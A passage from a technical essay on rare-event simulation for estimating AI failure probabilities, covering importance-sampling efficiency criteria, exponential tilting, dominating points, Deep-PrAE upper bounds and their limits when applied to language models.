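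The shifted bell curve is logarithmically efficient and works very well, but logarithmic efficiency doesn't guarantee good performance. Suppose another estimator has m = (ln 1/p)¹⁰. This also grows more slowly than any power of 1/p, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient. At p = one in a million, its m is about 250 billion, while direct sampling has an m of one million, about 250,000 times smaller. The logarithmically efficient estimator overtakes direct sampling only when p falls below about 3 in 10¹⁶. Bounded relative error has a milder form of the same weakness, since the constant B can be enormous.

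Polynomial efficiency sets a more specific limit on the growth of the relative error, σ/p. Nagaraj and colleagues call an estimator polynomially efficient of degree s if σ/p grows no faster than cˢ. The shifted curve has degree 1/2. But this criterion depends on the choice of rarity parameter. If p were 1/c², direct sampling would have a relative error of about c, so it would be polynomially efficient of degree 1. The criterion implies logarithmic efficiency only when p falls faster than every power of 1/c, as it does for a normal tail.

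The remaining criteria concern higher moments, meaning averages of higher powers of Y. An estimator has a bounded relative moment of order k if E[Yᵏ]/pᵏ stays bounded, which for k = 2 is the same as bounded relative error. Bounded normal approximation requires the average of |Y − p|³, divided by σ³, to stay bounded.

| Criterion | Requirement as p → 0 | What it buys | Shifted bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
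| Vanishing relative error | σ/p → 0 | Eventually one run is enough | No |
| Bounded relative error | σ/p ≤ B | B²/r² runs at every p | No |
| Polynomial efficiency | σ/p ≤ K·cˢ | K²c²ˢ/r² runs | Yes, s = 1/2 |
| Logarithmic efficiency | ln E[Y²]/ln p → 2 | Runs grow more slowly than any power of 1/p | Yes |
| Bounded relative moment of order 4 | E[Y⁴]/p⁴ bounded | A usable estimate of σ, if σ stays comparable to p | No |
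| Bounded normal approximation | E\|Y − p\|³/σ³ bounded | Intervals whose coverage does not worsen as p falls | No |

Vanishing relative error implies bounded relative error, which implies logarithmic efficiency. A bounded moment of any order implies bounded moments of every lower order. *Efficiency of importance sampling estimators* (2007) proves that bounded normal approximation is strictly stronger than bounded relative error, which is strictly stronger than logarithmic efficiency.

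For a nonnegative estimator, bounded normal approximation implies a bounded third relative moment. L'Ecuyer and colleagues suggest that the first could hold without the second if σ/p grows, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules this out. The square of E[Y²] is at most p·E[Y³], so when σ/p grows, the third moment grows faster than σ³. A bounded third relative moment doesn't always imply bounded normal approximation, because the implication can fail when σ/p tends to zero.

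### Why a small variance is not enough for an interval

A tester who wants a confidence interval needs σ, and normally estimates it from the same draws as p. *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, by Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, describes how this estimate often fails. In most tests the few draws that matter most never turn up, so the estimated variance is orders of magnitude too small and the tester would report a narrow interval around a wrong estimate of p. In the very few tests where one of those draws turns up, the estimated variance is huge.

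The accuracy of an estimated variance depends on the fourth moment of Y, because the variance is an average of squares. For the shifted curve at c = 4.75, the variance estimated from 540 draws has a relative error of about 14%, so the width of the interval is typically off by about 7%, which most testers would accept.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an example of an estimator with excellent variance but a poor fourth moment. A machine has two kinds of parts, two of each, and it fails when both parts of either kind are broken. When the rarity parameter ε is 0.1, p is about one in a million. Nearly all of p comes from one sequence of breakdowns, and the proposal produces that sequence almost every time. A second sequence has an original probability of 1 in 10¹⁴, so it hardly affects p. Under the proposal, it occurs once in 10¹² runs, and that run has a weight of 0.01, or 10,000 times p. As ε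 shrinks, the estimator's relative error tends to zero, but its fourth relative moment grows without limit. Making the second sequence 1/ε⁴ times as likely under the proposal fixes the problem for every moment.

Here the neglected sequence contributes almost nothing to p. If it had accounted for half of p, the test would have gone wrong in the same way as the loaded dice that never showed ten ones.

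The interval also relies on the average of the runs being roughly normal. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the discrepancy. The true probability that the standardised average falls below any given value differs from the normal probability by at most

a · E|Y − p|³ / (σ³√n)

where a is a fixed constant. Tuffin and colleagues note that a can be 0.8 when σ is known, and that the coverage of the interval is wrong by at most twice this amount. With 540 draws at c = 4.75, the theorem guarantees only that a nominal 95% interval contains p in about 75% of repetitions. Its real coverage is probably much closer to 95%, since the theorem allows for the worst distribution with the same moments. Bounded normal approximation keeps this guarantee from deteriorating as p falls.

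With direct sampling, the exact interval avoids this problem, and *Uncertainty quantification and confidence intervals for naive rare event estimators* finds it conservative but safe. The exact interval requires a count of failures, so it doesn't apply to importance sampling, which produces a sum of unequal weights.

### Counting the cost of a run

None of the criteria so far includes computing time. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues, 2007), a short forerunner of the 2010 paper, shows how easily this omission can mislead. Anyone can give a poor estimator bounded relative error by redefining one "run" as the average of many. If one run of direct sampling means 1/p separate trials, its relative error is about 100% for every p, so it satisfies the criterion even though the computing time per run grows without limit as p shrinks.

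The usual remedy is to compare estimators by variance multiplied by computing time. If one run takes time t, the quantity to compare is

t · σ²/p²

Huang (2013) points out in *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* that the product of variance and computing time doesn't depend on the number of runs, because doubling the runs halves the variance and doubles the time. An estimator that halves the variance but takes three times as long per run is less efficient, because this product is 1.5 times as large.

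An estimator that looks poor can prove efficient once the time per run is counted. In *New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation*, Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin study a reliability problem in which the time per run matters most, and find that some techniques that work well do not meet the standard criteria. In their example, as described by Blanchet and colleagues, m grows like 1/ε as the rarity parameter ε shrinks, but the time per run falls in proportion to ε, so the product of the two stays bounded.

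L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that if running times vary enough, a fixed budget may run out before even one run finishes, a risk that the average time can fail to reveal. Testers who evaluate AI agents on long tasks should therefore look at the longest runs as well as the average.

For language models, most of the computation can come before the first useful draw. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event often, and use that copy as the proposal. One set of tests estimates how often GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, writes three chosen words in a given order within ten tokens (words or word fragments). The estimate has to be within a factor of ten of p in 95% of repetitions.

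For "the", "was" and "and", p is 2.6 in 1,000. The trained proposal needs 96 draws and direct sampling needs 1,156, but the proposal uses 59 times as much computing once training is included. For "the", "was" and "connect", p is 1.25 in a million. The proposal needs 1,152 draws and direct sampling needs 2.4 million, and direct sampling uses 35 times as much computing as the proposal, even with training included.

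Dividing the compute needed for direct sampling by the reported gain implies that the method uses roughly as much compute as 68,000 direct draws for every event of this kind. By the rule of three, direct sampling needs about 3/p draws to meet the same standard, so training saves compute only when p is below about 1 in 23,000.

### One model has no limit

All these criteria describe a limit as failures become ever rarer, but a developer usually has one model, one kind of failure and one value of p. The same event could be placed in one family for which the estimator has bounded relative error and in another for which it doesn't, without changing the accuracy of the estimate. That accuracy depends on m for this particular event, and m depends partly on failures that the test may never have drawn.

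A proof about a limit is still useful when the family of problems indexed by c actually exists. If the theory covers every c above some value, and the estimator agrees with direct sampling at c = 3, a tester has good reason to trust it at c = 6. To make the same argument for a language model, the tester has to find a parameter that serves the same role as c.

#### A severity threshold

The most natural candidate is a threshold on a severity score, like the toxicity threshold that Liu and colleagues use. Many judges are too coarse for this. Angell and colleagues use a judge for harmful answers that has only five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They count 0.75 and above as harmful, so they could raise the threshold only once, to 1.

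Even a perfectly fine-grained score would not let p approach zero without reaching it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token responses. Because that number is finite, some response has the highest score, and p is exactly zero for any threshold above that score. To get a true limit, the tester would also have to change the model or let the responses grow longer.

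Some failures have no natural score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. The tester can tell whether the agent did this, but no obvious number measures how close it came. In principle, the tester could score each partial response by the chance that it will end in failure. But calculating that score requires summing over every possible continuation, and the score before the first token is p itself, which the tester is trying to estimate. Training another model to predict the score requires examples of failure, which occur on average only once in every 1/p ordinary samples.

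Where a usable score exists, a tester can check the estimator at low thresholds, where failures are common. This check does not show that failures above a high threshold arise in the same way. For example, a model that is often mildly rude might reach the highest toxicity scores by quoting someone, and a proposal distribution tuned on rudeness could miss those failures.

#### A path from an unsafe model to a safe one

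Another candidate can be built from a technique that Angell and colleagues use to find good proposals. They make a model less safe by adding a "steering vector" of adjustable strength to its internal activations. They can also mix the unsafe model with the original at every token, drawing the next token from the original with probability α and from the unsafe model with probability 1 − α. As α rises from 0 to 1, the mixture turns into the original.

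A tester could treat each mixture as a separate model to evaluate. Near the unsafe end, failures are common enough to check the estimator by direct sampling. The check needs more samples as α rises, and it becomes impractical before α reaches 1, where the mixture is the model whose failure rate the tester wants to know. The family ends at α = 1 with p still above zero, so it has no rare-event limit.

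The untested part of the path could differ from the rest. For example, an unsafe mixture might usually fail by agreeing to a harmful request in its first sentence, while the original model's few remaining failures might begin with a refusal and go wrong later. Good results on the unsafe mixtures would then be weak evidence about the original model.

#### A graded set of events

Yang and colleagues keep the model fixed and change the event. Their three sets of tests cover 319 events, the rarest with a probability of about one in a billion. A given word appearing in a response is unlikely to be dangerous, but its probability can be calculated accurately in another way. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so even a response without the target word provides information about how likely that word was.

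These events aren't successively rarer versions of one event, and rarity alone doesn't determine how many draws each needs. The probability p that GPT-2 writes "the", "was" and "village" in that order is 5.8 in a million, and the trained proposal needs 512 draws. For "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, p is somewhat lower, at 3.7 in a million, but the proposal needs 4,096 draws. Three words can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover all of them. A real failure that can happen in hundreds of ways could need many more draws than either event.

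### The work-growth exponent

Each of these families can provide events of known or measurable probability, but none provides a limit that would let a tester apply the criteria as they stand. A tester can still use the events to measure how quickly the required work grew over the tested range of p. The measure described here, a work-growth exponent, is a proposal and not an established criterion.

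The tester chooses an accuracy standard and a set of events whose probabilities are known independently. For each event, the tester finds the work W that the estimator needs to meet the standard, and then fits

W ≈ A · (1/p)ᵇ

On a graph of log W against log(1/p), the exponent b is the slope. Direct sampling has b = 1, because an event ten times rarer takes ten times the work. An efficient method has b near 0. For the shifted bell curve, b is about 0.06 for probabilities between one in a thousand and one in a million, and about 0.02 between one in a billion and one in a trillion. If the standard is a fixed relative error and every run takes the same amount of work, logarithmic efficiency means b tends to 0 as the events in the family get rarer.

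Both numbers in the formula matter. The estimator with m = (ln 1/p)¹⁰ has an exponent of about 0.7 at one in a million. By its exponent alone, it looks better than direct sampling, but it needs 250,000 times as much work.

If W is the number of draws after training, a straight-line fit to the results for three-word events in Yang and colleagues' paper gives b ≈ 0.31 for words in a fixed order and b ≈ 0.37 for words in any order. Direct sampling gives b = 1.00 in both cases. The fitted slopes are rough because each set has only five events. Their standard 95% intervals are 0.18 to 0.44 for the fixed order and 0.09 to 0.65 for any order.

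Between the two rarest events in each set, the local exponent is about 0.5 for the fixed order and 0.6 for any order. Both are higher than over the more common events, a rise that the average slope doesn't show. Two points are weak evidence, but the trend is contrary to what logarithmic efficiency would predict.

If W includes training, the exponent b is close to zero, because the total stays between about 66,000 and 71,000 direct draws for all ten events. That accurately describes the work these estimates took, but it would be a poor guide to much rarer events, where the growing number of draws would eventually take more work than training. A developer should therefore report the fixed work of training separately and calculate b from the work that follows it.

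Yang and colleagues found that measuring relative error, the obvious accuracy standard, takes an impractical number of repetitions. An estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the total of squared relative errors, while an estimate that is too low adds at most 1. A few extreme results can therefore dominate the average, and a short test will probably contain none of them. A standard such as "within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions" is easier to check, although it doesn't measure how far off the other 5% are.

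The proposal may vary too. Ridder and Tuffin (2012) note that many rare-event estimators are adaptive, meaning they learn their settings from earlier random draws. The method of Yang and colleagues is adaptive, so training it again could produce a better or worse proposal for the same event. A tester should repeat the training as well as the sampling before calculating b.

An exponent is most reliable within the range of probabilities used to estimate it. The rarest any-order event had a probability of 3.7 in a million and took 4,096 draws. For a similar event with a probability of one in a billion, an exponent of 0.37 implies about 88,000 draws and one of 0.6 implies about 590,000. Direct sampling would need 3 billion, so the method would probably still need far fewer. But a tester who planned for 88,000 draws could need nearly seven times as many, and the exponent guarantees nothing about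 a kind of failure unlike any of the test events.

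## Designing a sampler from large-deviations theory

An evaluator needs a proposal before applying the efficiency criteria. Finding a good one requires some idea of how the rare event comes about, which is the subject of large-deviations theory, a branch of probability. The theory shows that when a rare event happens, it nearly always happens in the least unlikely way. How unlikely that way is determines how fast the event's probability falls as the event becomes rarer.

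### The least unlikely way

If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the probability of at least 70 heads is about 39 in a million. When this happens, there are exactly 70 heads 59% of the time. Results such as 85 heads are so much less likely that they add almost nothing to the probability. The extra heads are usually spread throughout the run rather than concentrated in one streak, much as if the coin had a 70% chance of landing heads on each toss.

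For n tosses and a share x above one half, the probability that at least a share x of the tosses are heads is roughly e^(−nI(x)), where

I(x) = x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))

Mathematicians call I the rate function. It is zero for an even split and rises as the split becomes more lopsided. At x = 0.7 it is 0.0823 per toss. For 100 tosses the formula gives 267 in a million, which is nearly seven times too high. For 1,000 tosses the true probability of 700 heads or more is about 9 in 10³⁸. The formula's estimate is about 21 times too high, but its logarithm is within 4% of the true logarithm. The theory gets the exponent right and leaves out factors that change more slowly. Logarithmic efficiency doesn't depend on those factors either, which is why the two are used together.

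The general statement is the large-deviations principle, which Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, use to study tilted proposals. A family of distributions Pₙ satisfies the principle with rate function I if, for every event A with a regular enough boundary,

(1/n) ln Pₙ(A) → −inf I(x), taken over all x in A

as n grows. (For other events, the limiting values only have to lie between the result for A without its boundary and the result for A with its boundary included.) The infimum, "inf", is the lowest price of any outcome in A. Only the lowest price matters because the others fall behind exponentially. If an event can happen in two ways, at prices of 0.10 and 0.12, then at n = 1,000 the second way is about 500 million times less likely than the first.

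### Exponential tilting

This suggests a proposal: make the least unlikely way of failing the typical outcome. For the coin, the tester simulates one that lands heads 70% of the time. A run with exactly 70 heads then has an importance weight of

(0.5/0.7)⁷⁰ × (0.5/0.3)³⁰ ≈ 0.000267

which is e^(−100·I(0.7)). Each further head multiplies the weight by 3/7, so no run that counts can have a larger weight than this. The ratio m, the second moment divided by p², is therefore at most 6.8. A relative error of 10% takes at most 580 runs, where direct sampling needs 2.5 million. For 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, m is at most 21 and about 2,000 runs are enough, although p is smaller by 33 orders of magnitude.

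Biasing the coin is an example of exponential tilting. The general recipe multiplies the original distribution by an exponential factor:

Q(x) = P(x) · e^(s·x − λ(s)), where λ(s) = ln E[e^(s·X)]

The vector s sets the direction and strength of the tilt, and λ(s) keeps the total probability at 1. The rate function I(y) is the largest value of s·y − λ(s) over all s. To build the proposal, the tester finds the failure point a with the lowest I and uses the s that maximizes s·a − λ(s). The tilted distribution then has its mean at a. For a normal distribution, tilting only moves the bell curve, so the shifted curve used earlier for the normal tail is a tilted proposal.

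In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain when this works. The importance weight of a draw x is

e^(−I(a)) · e^(−s·(x − a))

The second factor depends on which side of a flat boundary x lies, where the boundary passes through a and is perpendicular to s. The factor is at most 1 beyond the boundary but can be very large on the near side. If every failure lies beyond the boundary, the second moment is at most e^(−2I(a)). Under mild conditions p itself falls like e^(−I(a)), apart from factors that change more slowly, so the second moment is close to p² on a logarithmic scale and the proposal is logarithmically efficient. A convex failure set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, always lies beyond the boundary.

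The test is stricter than it needs to be. Dieker and Mandjes prove an exact condition for a single tilt. When the inputs are independent standard normal variables, a tilt that centres the proposal at a is logarithmically efficient exactly when no failures lie inside the sphere centred at −a with radius 2|a|. In one dimension, a proposal centred at 4.5 is therefore efficient exactly when no failures lie between −13.5 and 4.5.

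### A proposal that misses most of the failures

Suppose a failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above 4.5 or below −4. The true failure probability is about 35 in a million. A tester who knows only of the failures above 4.5 centres the proposal distribution there.

| | Above 4.5 | Below −4 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 3.4 in a million | 31.7 in a million |
| Chance that one draw from the proposal lands there | 50% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |
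| Importance weight of such a draw | At most 0.00004 | At least 1.6 trillion |

With 10,000 draws, the tester will almost certainly report a failure probability of about 3.4 in a million, with an observed relative error of 2.3% and a 95% interval from about 3.25 to 3.55 in a million, although the true probability is ten times higher. The chance that the test includes even one draw below −4 is about 1 in 10 trillion. Such a draw would raise the estimate to more than 160 million, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. These rare draws give the estimator a true m of about 3.5 × 10¹⁷, which is 12 trillion times worse than direct sampling.

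As with the loaded dice that never showed ten ones, the observed variance gives no hint of the missing failures. Arief and colleagues prove that this is the normal outcome for a whole family of events, with failures above γ or below −kγ, for any k between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred at γ. As γ grows, the true m grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only as fast as a power of γ, then the estimate settles near the probability of the upper tail alone, and the value of m that the tester observes grows only in proportion to γ. (The limit of 3 agrees with the sphere condition, which in one dimension requires any other failures to be at least three times as far from the origin as the centre of the proposal.)

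Glasserman and Wang studied failures of this kind in 1997. According to Dieker and Mandjes, Glasserman and Wang altered two textbook problems, whether a random walk crosses a level and whether an average exceeds a threshold, so that the relative error of the standard tilt grew without limit. They were also the first to observe that the tilt recommended by the theory can do worse than direct sampling.

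In a simple example, Dieker and Mandjes average n pairs of independent standard normal variables, and the event occurs if the first average is at least 1.5 or the second is at least 1. The most likely point in the event is (0, 1), so a sampler designed from the theory tilts towards it. The number of runs needed for a fixed relative error then grows like e^(0.875n), compared with e^(0.5n) for direct sampling. At n = 50, where the event's probability p is about 8 in 10 trillion, the tilt needs some 90 million times as many runs as direct sampling, by direct calculation.

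The practical danger is much smaller in this example than in the two-tail one. At n = 50 the neglected region contributes only about 2 parts in 100 trillion of p, compared with 90% in the two-tail example, so the tilted estimate would nearly always be accurate despite its very high variance. Both proposals fail on relative error, which is one reason to consider criteria that do not rest on variance.

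A single compromise tilt can sometimes help. In the same example, the best such tilt moves the mean to (1/6, 2/3), and the number of runs needed then grows only like e^(n/12). Dieker and Mandjes report that a billion draws from this tilt at n = 50 contained no failures, and they warn against it for that reason. But about 0.9% of the draws should have had a second average above 1 and so counted as failures. They probably simulated the much rarer event in which both averages are large. By direct calculation, this tilt needs about 140,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10%.

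Dieker and Mandjes prove that if the rate function is strictly convex and two failure points tie for its lowest value in the failure set, no single tilt is efficient. Guyader and Touchette (2020), in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, give a framework for determining whether a given proposal is logarithmically efficient. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study proposals that are not necessarily optimal, because efficient ones are hard to construct in practice.

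### Dominating points

The usual remedy is to use several tilts at once, one for each part of the failure set. The points that the tester has to tilt towards are the dominating points. For normal inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, they are a set of failure points such that every failure x satisfies

(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

for at least one point a in the set. In words, every failure lies beyond the flat boundary through at least one dominating point. Each dominating point is also the most likely failure in its own part of the failure set, and removing any of them would leave some failures uncovered. A convex failure set has one dominating point. The two-tail event has two, at 4.5 and −4.

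The tester draws from the combined proposal by picking one of the r dominating points at random and sampling from a bell curve centred there. The weight of any failure is then at most r·e^(−I(a₁)), where a₁ is the point with the smallest value of I. Covering r points therefore raises the bound on the second moment by at most a factor of r, while leaving one out can make the second moment arbitrarily large. Including an unnecessary point is thus much safer than omitting one that matters.

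For the two-tail event, choosing each centre half the time gives an m of about 9.1, so a relative error of 10% takes about 810 draws. With 10,000 draws, the observed relative error would be 2.8%, slightly higher than the 2.3% that the wrong proposal appears to achieve, so a tester who picked the proposal with the lower observed error would pick the wrong one.

### Small neural networks

We can read the dominating points of the two-tail event off the definition of failure, but we have to search for those of a neural network. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, search for them with an optimisation program. Failure here means that the network's output g(x) reaches a threshold γ. Their method first finds the most likely input that causes a failure. It then excludes everything beyond the flat boundary through that point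 and looks for the most likely failure in what remains, repeating these steps until the optimiser establishes that no failures are left.

The last step depends on the network being piecewise linear. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear function. Representing each neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1 turns the search into a mixed-integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem. A solver that runs to completion can prove that it has found the best point or that no such point exists, whereas a random search that finds nothing does not prove that there is nothing to find. The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the solving time can grow much faster.

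Bai and colleagues prove that the resulting proposal is logarithmically efficient as γ rises. They assume that the inputs follow a known normal distribution, or a known mixture of normal distributions, and that the network's output exceeds every threshold with some positive probability. The second assumption excludes some of the models they test. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, has a maximum output, so the probability of exceeding any γ above that maximum is zero. In the experiments, they instead keep the threshold fixed and make failures rarer by narrowing the input distribution.

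Their networks are tiny by current standards. Two have two inputs and two hidden layers, with 100 neurons in the first layer and 50 or 100 in the second. On one of these two problems, the relative error of their method grew about fourfold over the range of rarities they tried, compared with elevenfold for a cruder proposal that picks inputs uniformly from a square. On the other, the failure set had two separate parts, and the search found a dominating point in each.

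The third network has two hidden layers and 20 neurons, and classifies telescope images from ten numerical features. Bai and colleagues took an image that the network classified correctly, added random noise to its features, and estimated how often the classification changed. The search found 217 dominating points, compared with 53 for a random forest trained for the same task. With 50,000 draws, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level they tried. But in the two-tail example, a narrow interval was compatible with missing 90% of the failures. The stronger evidence that failures were not missed is that the search continues until none remain outside the regions it has covered.

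### Asking only for an upper bound

The optimiser requires the network's equations. A tester who can only run a system and observe whether it fails has to learn the shape of the failure set from examples, and the learned shape will contain mistakes. In Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), Arief and colleagues learn a set that wrongly includes some harmless inputs but contains every failure, which they call an outer approximation. Its probability is therefore an upper bound on p, and the tester can estimate this bound efficiently by finding the dominating points of the outer approximation.

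This approach needs a weaker standard of success. The ordinary efficiency certificate limits errors in both directions. An estimator p̂ meets the "upper-bound relaxed efficiency certificate" if, for given ε and δ between 0 and 1,

P(p̂ − p < −εp) ≤ δ with n ≥ Õ(ln(1/p))

where n is the number of runs and Õ stands for growth no faster than some polynomial. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the estimate may fall more than 10% below p in at most 5% of tests, and it may be too high by any amount. Between a p of one in a million and one in a billion, ln(1/p) rises only from 13.8 to 20.7, so the required number of runs can grow slowly, while for direct sampling it grows a thousandfold.

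Let p̄ be the probability of the cover. An estimator that is accurate for p̄ meets the relaxed certificate for p, however much larger the cover is than the failure set. This is because p̄ is at least p, so any estimate more than 10% below p is also more than 10% below p̄.

The certificate does not guarantee that the bound is tight. A program that always returned 1 without running the system would satisfy it for every p. A useful result therefore needs separate evidence that the cover is not too large. Arief and colleagues also construct an inner approximation, whose probability is a lower bound on p. The gap between the two bounds shows how much uncertainty about p the method leaves.

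#### How the cover avoids missing failures

Ordinarily, no finite sample can show that a learned set contains every failure. Deep-PrAE therefore relies on a strong assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Under this assumption, if an input causes a failure, so does any input that is at least as large in every coordinate. In a car-following test, for example, if a certain pattern of braking by the car in front leads to a crash, then braking at least as hard at every moment must also lead to one.

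Under this assumption, if a pattern of braking did not cause a crash, no gentler pattern can cause one either. Each safe input therefore rules out failures in the rectangular box between itself and the origin, and everything outside these boxes is a possible failure. This cover includes every failure as long as the assumption holds and the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks one failure as safe, the cover could leave out many others in that input's box.

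The boxes leave a jagged boundary with many unnecessary dominating points. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate safe inputs from failures, then adjusts its threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The smoother boundary has fewer dominating points, and a mixed-integer program finds them. The method also needs a known, light-tailed input distribution, meaning one in which the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast.

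A tight cover is much harder to learn when there are more input variables. Arief and colleagues derive a limit on how many harmless inputs the cover includes. Part of this limit depends on a term that shrinks roughly like n₁^(−1/d), where n₁ is the number of training examples and d is the number of input variables. Halving this term takes about four times as many examples with two variables and about 33,000 times as many with 15.

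#### The experiments

Arief and colleagues compared Deep-PrAE with direct sampling and two general-purpose methods. The cross-entropy method fits a proposal to failures at an easy threshold, then raises the threshold and fits it again. Splitting copies the runs that come closest to failure. Both can work on a system whose equations are unknown, but neither guarantees that it has found every failure region.

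| Event | Random inputs | Upper bound from Deep-PrAE | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point in the plane lands in a set with two dominating points | 2 | Above p at every threshold tried | Cross-entropy with one bell curve about 50% too low, splitting 30–40% too low |
| A point lands outside a sphere | 5 | Above p | Cross-entropy too low, even with 75 bell curves |
| A ten-step random walk crosses a level | 10 | Above p, by a factor of up to 2.5 | Direct sampling with a relative error of 15% after a million runs |
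| A self-driving car hits the car in front | 15 | Above the other methods' estimates (p unknown) | No crashes in direct sampling |

The first event has a probability of 4.1 in 10²⁴ at one threshold. The single bell curve covered only one of the two dominating points and missed about half of p, yet its observed relative error was below 5% at nearly every threshold. Cross-entropy did well with two bell curves, so the experiment shows the danger of a proposal that is too simple, not that cross-entropy always fails.

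The sphere is a harder test because it has infinitely many dominating points, one in every direction. Deep-PrAE replaced the sphere with a cover that had 49 dominating points when the network had 10 hidden neurons and 153 when it had 20. The larger network gave a tighter bound. Cross-entropy with 50 bell curves used a proposal about as complex as the 49-point cover, but its estimate was too low.

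In the first experiment, the upper bound from the original jagged cover was up to 100 times higher than the bound from the network's cover, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. The network's cover contains the jagged one by construction, so it cannot have a lower probability if both use the same training examples. Arief and colleagues attribute the gap to the jagged cover's extra dominating points. But extra points add variance without changing the average estimate, so the cause was probably noise or a difference in how they implemented the two methods. The observed relative error of the jagged cover's estimate exceeded 500% at the highest threshold, which is consistent with noise.

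In the driving example, the car in front changes its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute, which gives 15 random inputs. At one setting, the network's cover had 42 dominating points and the jagged cover had 5,644. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 simulated drives, which took about 400 seconds in total, were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, with a relative error of around 1%. They estimate that direct sampling would take 3.7 months. The 1% is the error in estimating the cover's probability and doesn't include the difference between that probability and the true crash rate.

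The driving result also depends on the assumption that harder braking never prevents a crash. To check it, Arief and colleagues plotted crashes and safe drives for pairs of the first five inputs while holding the others constant. The plots looked monotone. This is reasonable evidence for a simple driving model, but the plots do not cover all combinations of the 15 inputs, and one exception would break the guarantee. For systems that are not monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation of the inputs into a space where the assumption holds.

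### Where a language model falls short

These methods require importance weights, which are unusually easy to calculate for a language model's responses. The model computes the probability of every token it writes, so a tester with access to those probabilities can calculate the weight of a response exactly. No comparable formula exists for user messages. A developer can replay stored messages but cannot calculate the probability that a user will send a particular new one. Reweighting the stored messages can make the dangerous ones more common in a test, but it cannot produce a dangerous message that nobody has yet sent.

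The failure set also has no obvious geometry. Tilting needs a direction in which failures lie, and Deep-PrAE needs an ordering in which one input can be more extreme than another in every respect. Text by itself provides neither. Adding the word "not" can make a harmful instruction harmless, and adding a polite sentence can make a refused request succeed. If text is represented as a list of numbers, increasing every number does not generally make the text more dangerous. If a tester learned a transformation that made failures monotone on the examples tried, the upper bound would be trustworthy only to the extent that the transformation also worked on untried examples.

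A complete search for dominating points is even less feasible for a language model. GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 37,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers and uses all of them for every token. Its neurons have a smooth response instead of the sharp corner of a ReLU, and its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, multiply varying quantities together. The network is therefore not piecewise linear, and the method of Bai and colleagues does not apply directly. A piecewise linear approximation would add its own error and still leave a far larger optimisation problem than the one for the telescope images.

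For some artificial events, such as three given words appearing in any order, a tester needs no search to list the ways the failure can happen. No such list exists for the ways an agent might delete important data. A tester can collect examples and build a proposal around them, but has no solver to show that the proposal covers every way.

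## Criteria that do not rest on variance

In the two-tail example, the tester centred the proposal at 4.5 and missed the failures below −4, which made up 90% of p. If the tester centres it at −4 instead, the test will miss only the other 10%. With 10,000 draws, the estimate will be 6% to 14% too low in about 95% of tests, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But its variance is still very large, because the ratio m of the second moment to p² is about 2.2 × 10¹⁵, nearly 80 billion times as large as for direct sampling. Almost all of the second moment comes from draws above 4.5, and a test has only about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of including one.

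Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that relative variance is the wrong criterion for an estimator like this. Testers care about variance because a small variance guarantees, by Chebyshev's inequality, that the estimate will seldom be far from p. But a huge variance doesn't mean the estimate will often be far from p, because the variance can come entirely from draws too rare to appear in any test of practical size.

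### Probabilistic efficiency

Bai and colleagues start from the requirement that the inequality was meant to guarantee, which is that the estimate misses p by more than a fraction ε of p with probability at most δ. The discrepancy is the smallest ε that meets this requirement for a given δ. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for every δ, the discrepancy tends to zero as p tends to zero, while the number of draws n grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if the discrepancy only has to stay below some limit smaller than 1. Every logarithmically efficient estimator is also strongly probabilistically efficient, but the converse is false.

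The cap on n matters because a large enough sample from the proposal at −4 would include a draw above 4.5 and ruin the estimate. A logarithmically efficient estimator, by contrast, always benefits from more draws.

To prove that an estimator qualifies, they split the failures into a part that the proposal covers well and a part that it neglects. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two parts, σ₁² the variance of one run if only the covered part counts, and q₂ the chance that one draw from the proposal lands in the neglected part. As long as nq₂ is below δ, the discrepancy is at most

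√(σ₁² / (n p₁² (δ − nq₂))) + p₂/p

The square root term is ordinary sampling error, and p₂/p is the neglected share of p. The enormous weights in the neglected part do not appear in the bound because δ already accounts for the tests that contain such a draw. For the proposal at −4, with 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the bound is 19%.

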